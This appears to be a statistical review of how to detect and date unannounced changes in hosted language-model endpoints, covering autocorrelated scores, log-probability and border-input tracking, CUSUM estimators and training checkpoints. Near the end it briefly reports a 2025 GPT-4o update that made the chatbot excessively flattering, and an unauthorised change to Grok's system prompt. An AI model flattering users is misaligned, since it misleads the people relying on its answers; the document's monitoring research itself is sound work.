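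A slow part of this size is easy to overlook. It makes up one ninth of the variance of a single score, so the autocorrelation of the scores at a gap of one hour is only 0.09. In a record of 500 hours, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.045. An analyst who fitted an AR(1) model to the scores would take 0.09 for $\rho$ and get an $\omega^2$ of about 11, little more than half the true value, because the correlation, though weak, lasts for many hours.

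### What reusing the same prompts does

Some prompts are easier than others. If prompt $j$ passes with probability $p_j$ and the average of these probabilities is $\bar p$, then for a fixed set of prompts

$$v = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(1-p_j) = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j-\bar p)^2.$$

A script that drew new prompts from a large pool every hour would have the full $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Reusing the same prompts removes the last term, the variation between prompts. The running example's 1,600 is therefore an upper limit, reached only if every prompt passes 80% of the time. If half the prompts always passed and the other half passed 60% of the time, $v$ would be 1,200.

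The reduction can be much larger in practice. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for about three quarters of the variance in a score, so reusing the same problems reduces sampling noise about as much as using four times as many new ones.

In *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, Bashah, Huixin and colleagues (2026) put the same 780 prompts about dental emergencies to five chatbots every day for a week. DeepSeek-R1 answered between 716 and 720 of them correctly each day. The standard deviation of those counts is 1.5, whereas using new prompts each day, with the same average difficulty, would give 7.5.

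Reused prompts also make ordinary significance tests misleading. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares the situation to testing the same patients before and after a treatment, where the variances of the two results do not simply add. Bashah and colleagues used a chi-square test, which treats each day's answers as an independent sample. It gave a p-value of 0.54 for ChatGPT-5.2's rise from 723 correct answers on the first day to 737 on the last. If the model's answers were as repeatable as DeepSeek-R1's, a rise of 14 would be far too large to be sampling noise. Several runs on one day would have shown how repeatable its answers were.

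The drawback is that the result applies only to those prompts. Zhou and Wen calculate that, on their benchmark, rerunning the same problems can narrow a confidence interval for general ability by at most 23%, because the choice of problems remains a source of error. This matters less for dating a change, since the running sum compares results on the same prompts over time. But the record will not show an update that changes only behaviour the prompts don't test. To detect changes that cancel out in the average, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) samples every prompt 50 times, enough to estimate changes in the pass probability of individual prompts.

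A published test–retest correlation is different from the autocorrelation that matters here, though the two are easily confused. *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research* reports retest correlations of factual accuracy of 0.77 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These correlations compare scores on individual items at two times, and they are high mainly because hard items stay hard. An operator can use them to judge how much is gained by reusing prompts, but not to tell whether a low average score at 10:00 makes a low one at 11:00 more likely.

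### Correlation within a single run

Answers from the same run can be correlated even if successive runs are independent. Suppose disturbances lasting only a few minutes shift all the answers in a run together, by an amount that varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. This adds 1 to $\omega^2$, while a slow variation of the same size with a correlation time of 6 hours adds 12. Spreading the same prompts over the whole hour would average out most of the brief disturbance.

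In this example, the correlation between any two answers would be only about 0.0006, far too small to notice by comparing pairs of answers. It matters because it applies to every pair among the 200 answers.

Shared chats can produce the same effect. İlgenli, Avcı and Köse (2026), in *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, asked five chatbots 26 questions about root canal treatment in three sessions on each of three days in July 2025. They opened a new chat for each session rather than for each question, so earlier answers could influence later ones. The p-value for differences in accuracy was 0.048 between sessions and 0.054 between days. Both results are borderline, and neither measures the size of the shared variation.

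### Possible sources of slow variation

Providers process many users' requests together in batches whose size depends on the load. Batch size can change an answer because computers round the result of every addition, so the total can depend on the order in which numbers are added. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the differences between identical requests to GPU programs that change the order of addition when the batch size changes. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different completions. With programs that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 were the same. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving frameworks have begun to adopt such programs,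 so this source of variation may disappear from some endpoints.

A change in a model's wording does not always change its average score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured accuracy at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24, a mathematics competition, but only 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. The variation almost vanished in 32-bit arithmetic. The smaller spread on the larger test suggests that rounding mostly flips individual answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and that these flips average out over more prompts, as sampling noise does.

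These flips could still cause slow variation. At temperature zero, a server that kept the same configuration for hours might repeat the same flipped answers in every run. Sampling at a higher temperature would draw new answers in each run. The experiment compared fixed configurations and did not measure how long a configuration lasts on a live service.

**Routing.** Besides moving requests between processors, a provider may mistakenly send some to a misconfigured server. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If affected requests passed 60% of the time instead of 80%, a 16% share would lower the overall pass rate by 3.2 points, and the rate would recover as the share fell. Hourly measurements of such shares do not seem to be public.

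If a service cached whole answers and returned them to repeated prompts, successive scores would contain the same sampling noise and be identical until the cached copies expired, however many prompts the script sent. An operator can check for this by looking for long answers that recur word for word at a temperature above zero. Caching only intermediate calculations has a milder effect, through rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites a study of the resulting numerical divergence, but there appear to be no published measurements of how either kind of caching affects scores over time.

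**Judges and live tools.** When a second model grades the answers, a change in that model shifts every score at once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that benchmark scores depend on the choice of judge, an effect benchmarks seldom measure. Nobody seems to have measured how much a hosted judge drifts from week to week. The same is true of live search, whose results change with the web. DeepSeek-R1 had web search on during its very stable week, which is mildly reassuring for medical questions with settled answers, but not for questions about the news.

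Earlier answers can influence later ones if a system carries them over, which is part of Xie's case against assuming exchangeability. Studies of repeated scores try to prevent this influence rather than measure it. For instance, Bashah and colleagues started a fresh session for every interaction. The size of the effect in a script that reuses sessions is therefore unknown.

### Daily and weekly cycles

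Traffic to a live model rises and falls with the working day, so its scores might too. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) ran the most detailed test, reported in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They asked a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 1. They report six significant periodic components, consistent with a daily rhythm that differs across the week, and attribute 20% of the variance of the ten-answer averages to these components.

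Their figures are also consistent with no slow variation. A single answer had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of $0.26^2/10 = 0.0068$. The variance of the actual averages, calculated from the six components' published strengths and their combined share of the variance, is 0.0069, which leaves almost no variance to attribute to a cycle. The analysis also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so pure noise would produce four or five significant results. Because noise has some power at every frequency, the strongest peaks add up to a sizeable share of the variance even when there is no cycle.

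If the slow part had a standard deviation above roughly 0.03, it would probably have shown up as extra variance in the data. A standard deviation of 0.01, which corresponds to the 1 point in the running example, would not have. The study also covers only one question and one model.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a physics data-analysis task over five days that included a weekend. Replies were faster at the weekend, presumably because the load was lower, but average scores were fairly stable.

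### What daily scores show

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 fixed prompts at 2:00 every morning. In the second half of August 2026, no model's accuracy rose or fell consistently, but the rankings changed from day to day. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which averaged 73% and 72%, swapped places more than once. Sampling noise alone could explain this. Even if reusing the prompts removed three quarters of the usual variance, the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the weaker model would score higher on more than a third of days. A single run a day cannot separate this noise from real variation in the models.

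The daily counts that Bashah and colleagues published are enough to calculate autocorrelations at a gap of one day:

| Chatbot | Correct answers out of 780, lowest and highest day | Autocorrelation at one day |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 722–737 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 738–743 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 721–728 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 710–716 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 716–720 | −0.19 |

Seven independent values would give −0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Four of the five chatbots have values above that average, which is only weak evidence of positive correlation. ChatGPT-5.2's counts also look like a step, with 722 to 724 correct answers on the first three days and 730 to 737 on the last four. Seven days are too few to tell a step from slow variation, and a gradual shift in how the reviewers graded the answers would produce the same pattern.

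Scores vary more over longer periods. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same prediction tasks over 18 months. The prediction error differed from its mean by up to 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned model and 19% for GPT-3.5. These are maximum deviations, not standard deviations, and they may include the effects of model updates as well as slow variation. None of these studies provides a value of $\tau$ that an operator could use.

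### How often to measure

Multiplying the 95% half-width for least squares by the time between runs converts it to hours:

$$H = \frac{11\,\Delta}{\delta^2}\Bigl(\frac{v}{N} + \sigma_d^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\Bigr).$$

If the script sends $N$ prompts at every run and the runs come closer together, the first term shrinks towards zero. The second does not, because $\rho$ approaches 1 and $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ approaches $2\tau/\Delta$. The $\Delta$ cancels, which leaves

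$$H \;\to\; \frac{22\,\sigma_d^2\,\tau}{\delta^2}.$$

The half-width has a limit of 5.3 hours when the slow part is 1 point, the correlation time is 6 hours and the break is 5 points. The next table shows how the half-width approaches this limit with 200 prompts per run.

| Time between runs | Answers per day | Half-width from sampling noise | Half-width from slow variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
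| 24 hours | 200 | 84 hours | 11 hours | 95 hours |
| 6 hours | 800 | 21 hours | 5.7 hours | 27 hours |
| 1 hour | 4,800 | 3.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 15 minutes | 19,200 | 0.9 hours | 5.3 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 5 minutes | 57,600 | 0.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.6 hours |

Going from hourly runs to runs every five minutes costs twelve times as much and saves about three hours.

The limit of 5.3 hours is too high for a break this large, because it is shorter than $\tau$ and the long-run variance overstates the noise over such short periods. With hourly runs, the formula gives a 4.7% chance that a date nine hours late fits better than the true one. The exact chance for normal noise is 2.2%, and it would be 0.4% without slow variation. For a 2-point drop, the limit is 33 hours, more than five times $\tau$, so the approximation is much better.

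Once the runs are about $\tau$ apart, the contribution of the slow part is only 8% above its limit. With 4,800 answers a day, four runs of 1,200 prompts would give a half-width of 9.2 hours, almost as good as the 8.8 hours from hourly runs of 200. A single daily run of 4,800 would give 14.5 hours. Hourly runs are still better for large breaks, because four runs a day can only place a change within a six-hour gap.

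### Designing the measurements

The choice between more prompts and more runs depends on $v$, $\sigma_d^2$ and $\tau$, so it helps to estimate them before the model's behaviour changes. Repeating the whole prompt set a few times in quick succession gives $v$. Zhou and Wen found that two or three runs were enough to separate decoding noise from differences between problems. Estimating the slowly varying part takes weeks of data. Fresh sampling noise is independent between runs, so the covariance between successive scores estimates $\sigma_d^2\rho$ directly, and covariances at longer gaps show how fast the correlation fades.

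A control endpoint can remove part of the slow variation. The script alternates between the deployed model and a second model that has not changed, sending both the same prompts so that both are measured under the same conditions. The operator then uses the difference between their scores to date the change. If the slow variations in the two scores have equal variances $\sigma_d^2$ and a correlation of $r$, the slow variance of the difference is $2(1-r)\sigma_d^2$, which is smaller than $\sigma_d^2$ only if $r$ exceeds one half. The sampling variance doubles. At $r = 0.9$, a control would reduce the half-width from 8.8 to 8.1 hours with 200 prompts an hour to each endpoint, and from 6.2 to 2.8 hours with 800.

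The best control depends on the suspected source. An open-weight model on the operator's own hardware shares the judge, the tools and the script with the monitored endpoint, so subtracting its score removes drift in all three. It does not share the provider's server load. Another endpoint at the same provider might, but subtracting its score could also hide an infrastructure change that affected both endpoints.

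Shuffling the prompts in every run prevents a disturbance at a regular point in the run from always affecting the same prompts. Random order also helps in grading. İlgenli and colleagues anonymised the chatbots' answers and shuffled them before two specialists scored them. After a suspected change, an operator who stores every answer can have one fixed version of the judge regrade them all in random order. Any drift during the regrading then affects answers from before and after the change evenly instead of creating a step.

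Cycles need a different remedy because they repeat instead of fading. A script that runs at the same hour every day, like GardenBench, turns a daily cycle into a constant, but daily runs date a change poorly. With hourly runs, the operator can subtract the average score for each hour of the day, estimated from several weeks without a change. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend evenly spaced measurements that cover one or more whole weeks. For dating, whole weeks help the operator recognise a weekend effect, which would look like a change on Saturday morning in a record from Wednesday to Sunday.

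## What has tracking of deployed models found, and how well were the changes dated?

Much of the interest in tracking hosted models goes back to Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of two GPT-4 versions, which found that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell sharply between March and June 2023. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. The March model tended to answer "prime" and the June model "not prime" whatever the number, so they argued that the fall reflected a new default answer rather than a loss of mathematical ability. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also improved on some of the study's other tasks.

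A change in a model's default answer can be dated as well as a loss of ability can, provided that the measurement reveals it. If half the test numbers were prime and the model switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime", its accuracy would stay at 50%, and the running sum of accuracies would have no peak at the change. But the share of "prime" answers would drop from 100% to 0%, and the first measurement after the switch would date it.

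That comparison used two dated snapshots. Finding an unannounced change requires querying the same endpoint repeatedly, which is expensive with an ordinary benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues cite DailyBench, a project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. Its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### A test that needs one token

Chauvin and colleagues made repeated measurement cheap by sending a single letter, "x", and requesting one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Their test compares $N$ replies from one period with $N$ from another. For each token $i$ that appears in any reply, it averages the log probability over each period, which gives $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all $n_{\text{tok}}$ tokens:

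$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|.$$

Endpoints return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. The method then replaces the missing value with the smallest log probability in that reply, which is an upper limit on it. To get a p-value, the method shuffles the $2N$ replies between the two periods many times and computes the share of shuffles in which $S$ is at least as large as its original value.

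To measure sensitivity, the team built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models (290 in all). Some copies were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, either on all their weights or through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to the weights. The baselines were MMLU-ALG, which scores answers to 100 algebra questions, and MET, which compares the text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The AUC in the next table is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself.

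| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely, so the advantage of log-probability tracking in overall AUC is uncertain, but the difference in cost is certain. The advantage was clearer for small changes. When the researchers removed weights, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about one weight in 1,000 gone, whereas the algebra questions needed one in 16 and MET needed half. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for all three methods to detect because it changes the weights much less.

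TinyChange tests whether a method detects a change, not how accurately it dates one. Each comparison draws ten replies at random from the original model and ten from the copy, so the researcher already knows which replies belong to which model. The random draws also remove any slow variation from hour to hour. The main practical restriction is access to log probabilities. When the team queried endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 23% of those that responded returned them.

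### Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints

The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They collected over 1.7 million replies and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
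| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Most of these rates are very uncertain. If changes came independently at a constant rate, two changes in Azure's 1.6 endpoint-years would be compatible with a rate of about 0.15 to 4.5 per endpoint-year. The changes are probably not independent, since one update can affect several endpoints. Two of the 37 changes, both on free endpoints, also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models.

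Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download a fixed copy of such a model, but a provider may still change how its hosted endpoint serves it. The changes differed in kind. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer (the program that converts between text and tokens). On a Crusoe endpoint, a different token became the most likely reply.

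In June and July 2025, the team asked some providers about changes it had suspected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the team could not check its estimated dates against true ones.

### What date does the monitoring rule give?

For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used $S$ without the p-value. At each hourly query, they compared two adjacent windows of 24 replies each. They reported a change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, with the mean and standard deviation both computed over 100 values.

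If behaviour changes in a single step and noise is negligible, $S$ rises linearly as replies from after the change enter the later window. It reaches its peak, $D$, 24 hours after the change, when the later window contains only new replies and the earlier window only old ones, and falls back to zero over the next 24 hours. During the rise, $S$ is $mD/24$ after $m$ hours, so it first exceeds 1.0 after slightly more than $24/D$ hours.

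The error in the date depends on which moment the analyst assigns to that crossing. The analyst can date it to the latest reply, which gives an alarm time, or to the boundary between the two windows, 24 replies earlier.

| Peak of $S$ | Date if the latest reply marks the change | Date if the window boundary marks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 hours late | 7 hours early |
| 2 | 13 hours late | 11 hours early |
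| 4 | 7 hours late | 17 hours early |
| 10 | 3 hours late | 21 hours early |

The window boundary gives the right date for a clean step if the analyst waits for the peak of $S$ instead of using the first crossing. Chauvin and colleagues plot the dates of their 37 changes, but their rule does not specify whether a date marks the first crossing or the peak.

The rule also does not specify which 100 values the running mean covers in the 12-standard-deviation condition. If they include the current value, that value can never lie more than about 10 standard deviations above their mean, so the rule could never report a change. If they are the 100 values just before the current one, the rising statistic increases the mean and standard deviation it is compared with. For a noise-free step, the excess is 20 standard deviations in the second hour after the change, 13.4 in the third and 10.7 in the fourth.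 By the third hour, the last in which the excess is above 12, the statistic has reached only an eighth of its peak, so only changes with a peak above 8 would meet both conditions. A reference period that ends before the two 24-hour windows begin would avoid both problems.

These dates have no error bounds. The team chose the thresholds to limit false alarms when the true changes are unknown, and did not derive them from a model of the noise. The threshold of twelve standard deviations is less strict than it sounds, because neighbouring values of $S$ share nearly all their data. Even if the hourly replies were independent, the difference between the two window averages would have a correlation of 0.94 from one hour to the next. One hundred such values cover only about four days, and their standard deviation can easily be too small.

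The permutation test treats all $2N$ replies as exchangeable when nothing has changed, so serial dependence can raise its false-alarm rate. Suppose one token's log probability has normal AR(1) noise, and an analyst tests two adjacent 24-hour windows at the 5% level. The test would report a change in about 25% of unchanged records at $\rho = 0.5$ and in 48% at $\rho = 0.8$. These rates do not apply to the 37 reported changes, which came from the stricter thresholds, but they show that a small permutation p-value from consecutive hours does not prove that a dated change is real.

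### Dating one of these series with a CUSUM

The hourly log probabilities suit a location estimator because each reply is a short list of numbers, so the functional CUSUM applies directly, with a sum over tokens in place of the integral. An analyst would first choose a record with a fixed start and end, such as two calendar weeks, that contains one suspected change. They would then select tokens that appear in most replies on at least one side of the suspected change, and fill in missing values as the original test does. The estimator runs as it does for curves, with the least-squares weight if the change may be near an end of the record. Projecting every reply onto the estimated break gives one number per hour, from which the analyst can build a plug-in interval as for single scores.

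The filled-in values can make the method underestimate the size of the break, since a token that drops out of the top 20 may have fallen far below the smallest returned value. The estimated date can still be accurate because the filled-in values also shift at the change.

In an invented example, a single token's log probability has noise with standard deviation 0.2 and AR(1) correlation 0.5, so the long-run variance is $3 \times 0.04 = 0.12$. If the log probability falls by 0.5, the 95% half-width for least squares is $11 \times 0.12/0.25$, or 5.3 hours. The monitoring rule would not report this change, because $S$ would peak at about 0.5. If the log probability falls by 2, the half-width is only 20 minutes, and least squares would normally place the change between two successive hourly queries. $S$ would not cross 1.0 until 13 hours after the last unaffected reply.

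The extra precision comes from replies the monitor has already stored, so an operator could keep the rule as an alarm and run the estimator afterwards. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as something to explore, but they mean Page's control chart, which would give another alarm time.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints return no log probabilities, so a monitor sees only the chosen token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) for this case. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely reply. Even at temperature zero, tiny numerical differences between runs make the reply switch among these tokens.

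Such ties break easily. Suppose an update raises the score (the logit) of one of two tied tokens by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability moves from 50% to 50.5%, a change that would take tens of thousands of replies to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it moves to 88%. If the two scores had started one point apart, the same update would have no visible effect at the lower temperature, because the leading token would still be chosen practically every time. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature tends to zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in the weights grows without limit for almost every direction of change if the top tokens are tied, and tends to zero if one token leads.

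B3IT finds border inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one reply. It then collects 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs, and each later check needs only three replies per input. On TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best black-box alternative at a similar cost reached 0.61.

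For live monitoring, the researchers searched 93 endpoints for border inputs, found at least one on 53, and queried those 53 once a day for 23 days. At the endpoints' average price, even hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 a year each. (In a separate search of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one border input.)

The daily statistic was the total variation distance between the new replies and the reference replies, averaged over the prompts. For two distributions of tokens, this is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. The researchers reported a persistent change if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition.

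This rule yields a more definite date than the threshold on $S$, because the change lies between the last daily check below 0.5 and the first one above it. Noise should rarely shift that crossing if the replies are independent. For a prompt with an even split between two tokens, the distance reaches 0.5 only when all three replies agree, which has probability 1/4. All five prompts would reach 0.5 together on about one unchanged day in 1,000. The paper's analysis assumes independent replies, but if the same server configuration handled all three requests, the replies would agree more often and noise would shift the crossing more often.

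The rule also excludes breaks in the first four or last four days, which account for six of the 22 possible positions in a 23-day record. It can miss small updates too, because a small update may make the model always return one of the original tokens for each tied prompt. The distance for an evenly split prompt is then exactly 0.5, and chance imbalances in the reference replies determine whether the average is just above or just below 0.5. Replacing the whole model usually produces new tokens and raises the distance well above 0.5, so the eight reported cases may be mostly large changes.

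### Comparing dates with the providers' own

One of the eight changes has an official date. Together AI (2026), a company that hosts open-weight models, announced in its changelog on 29 January 2026 that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* matches a change on that endpoint to the announcement and plots the daily distances, but does not state how far apart the two dates are.

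The changelog gives a day but no hour, and B3IT queried the endpoint once a day. The comparison could therefore reveal an error of several days, but even an exact match could not show whether the estimated date was right to the hour or most of a day off.

The company and the researchers also disagree about how much the model changed. According to *Deprecations*, Together AI redirects an endpoint after three days' notice when the new model belongs to the same lineage and behaves much like the old one. More substantial changes get two weeks' notice and no redirect. Together AI treated the Mistral change as a compatible upgrade, while Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls the replacement an entirely different model. B3IT cannot settle the disagreement because border inputs can react to a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. An operator would need scores on the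 relevant tasks from before and after the change, and had little time to collect them because Together AI listed the replacement as deprecated 27 days later.

Two more of the eight changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the providers Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. The researchers suggest a link with Together AI's redirect of the same model on 23 January. This evidence is weaker because Together AI's announcement covered only its own service.

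The most precisely dated change in this work was to an access rule. Chauvin and colleagues found that between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models. Because such requests always succeeded before the change and always returned an error message afterwards, hourly queries date it to within one hour without an estimator.

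The well-known incidents of 2025 are less useful as checks. xAI said that an unauthorised change was made to the Grok bot's system prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Users noticed the bot's unprompted remarks about South Africa the same day. OpenAI dated an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT excessively flattering to 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April, after complaints over the weekend. Outsiders noticed both changes quickly, but from answers to many different questions, so they had no repeated measurement to which an estimator could be applied.

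An API monitor could also have missed both incidents. Grok's modified instructions applied to the bot on X, so a script that queried xAI's models directly would not have received them. The endpoint series that Chauvin and colleagues plot start in June 2025 or later. Operators who rely on a finished product such as a chatbot have to measure that product, because its system prompt can change while the endpoint stays the same.

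Providers can also be slow to notice their own faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure bugs went undetected for weeks. The share of affected requests varied, so a single date describes the bugs poorly.

### Detection without location

None of these tracking studies reports an estimated date, with an interval, for a change in a live model. They measure success by AUC, cost and the number of changes found, and a method can do well on all three while its dates are half a day off.

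Dima and colleagues generate two batches of text and compare features such as sentiment and vocabulary with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two distributions. The test can distinguish one model from another, but it dates a change only to the interval between the batches. If the model changes while the second batch is being collected, that batch contains text from both models, and the team studied how small a share of the new model's text the test could still detect.

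*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes in a stream of text or images as it arrives. Before each new item, the method uses past data to estimate how the stream may have shifted and places a notional bet on that estimate. Winnings count as evidence of a change, and the method raises an alarm when they pass a threshold. The theory assumes independent observations and bounds the average time to a false alarm as the set of reference data grows. In the experiments, 30 reference items were enough for good control of false alarms.

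Zhou and colleagues measure detection speed by the average delay, as Page did. Subtracting this average from an alarm time does not reliably date a particular change. If the average delay is 12 hours, one alarm might come 3 hours after the change and another after 30, and the method gives no interval for either.

Together AI's changelog can be used to test location estimators on real changes. It lists six redirects between 17 December 2025 and 29 January 2026, each with a date and a named endpoint. Anyone with stored hourly replies from those endpoints could estimate each date and its interval without looking at the changelog, then count how many intervals overlap the announced day. Six cases are too few to verify 95% coverage, but they would reveal intervals that are far too short. Chauvin's team is still monitoring many endpoints and plans a website with live results. If the team publishes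 the hourly replies as well as the alarms, and providers give the hour of each redirect, later changes could provide a much more precise test.

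## Can a shift be located among saved checkpoints?

Developers who train or fine-tune a model usually save checkpoints, which are copies of its weights at successive stages of training. If the finished model is worse than expected, they can retest any checkpoint with as many prompts as their budget allows, whereas a hosted model can't be retested once it is withdrawn. They can also test the checkpoints in random order, on the same hardware and with the same judge, so that server load and drift in the judge don't create a false step in the results.

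Saved checkpoints can never date a shift more precisely than the gap between them. *The Ignition Index* (2026) studies 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open language model, using an index fitted to the accuracy of probes on the model's layers. It applies PELT, a method that divides a record into segments and penalizes each change. PELT places a change at training step 256, and the neighbouring checkpoints are steps 128 and 512. The index was still low at step 128, so the rise could have come anywhere in the next 128 steps. Later gaps are far wider, and the last runs from step 64,000 to step 143,000. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), the accuracy of Pythia-1B on a grammar test climbs from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, a 30-fold range.

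Saving checkpoints more often narrows down the location of a shift only to a limit, because successive checkpoints share most of their weights. A quirk that raises or lowers the pass rate at one checkpoint may persist in the next few. The formula for slow variation in a live endpoint then applies, with training steps in place of hours. Suppose the effects of such quirks on the pass rate have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and a correlation time of 1,000 steps. The 95% interval for the location of a 2-point drop then has a half-width of at least 5,500 steps, however closely the checkpoints are spaced.

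### Noise that more prompts remove, and variation that they don't

Suppose an analyst sends $N$ prompts to checkpoint $i$ and collects $r$ answers to each. Apart from any trend or break, the variance of its score $X_i$ is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_i) = \frac{v}{Nr} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \sigma_c^2 .$$

As before, $v$ is the sampling variance of a single answer. $\sigma_q^2$ covers shifts in pass probability that are independent from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_c^2$ covers shifts that affect all prompts at one checkpoint together. More answers per prompt reduce only the $v$ term. More prompts reduce the $v$ and $\sigma_q^2$ terms but not $\sigma_c^2$.

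Re-testing an unchanged checkpoint measures only the first term. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores for fixed checkpoints under three sampling seeds, with 32 answers to each mathematics problem. The scores' standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary across the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models. The checkpoints were saved 1,000 steps apart. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean score.

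| Benchmark | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

For a model that solves 80% of GSM8K, 2.4% of the mean is 1.9 points. These figures combine all three terms of the formula and any remaining trend over the last 30,000 steps, so they are upper limits on $\sigma_c$.

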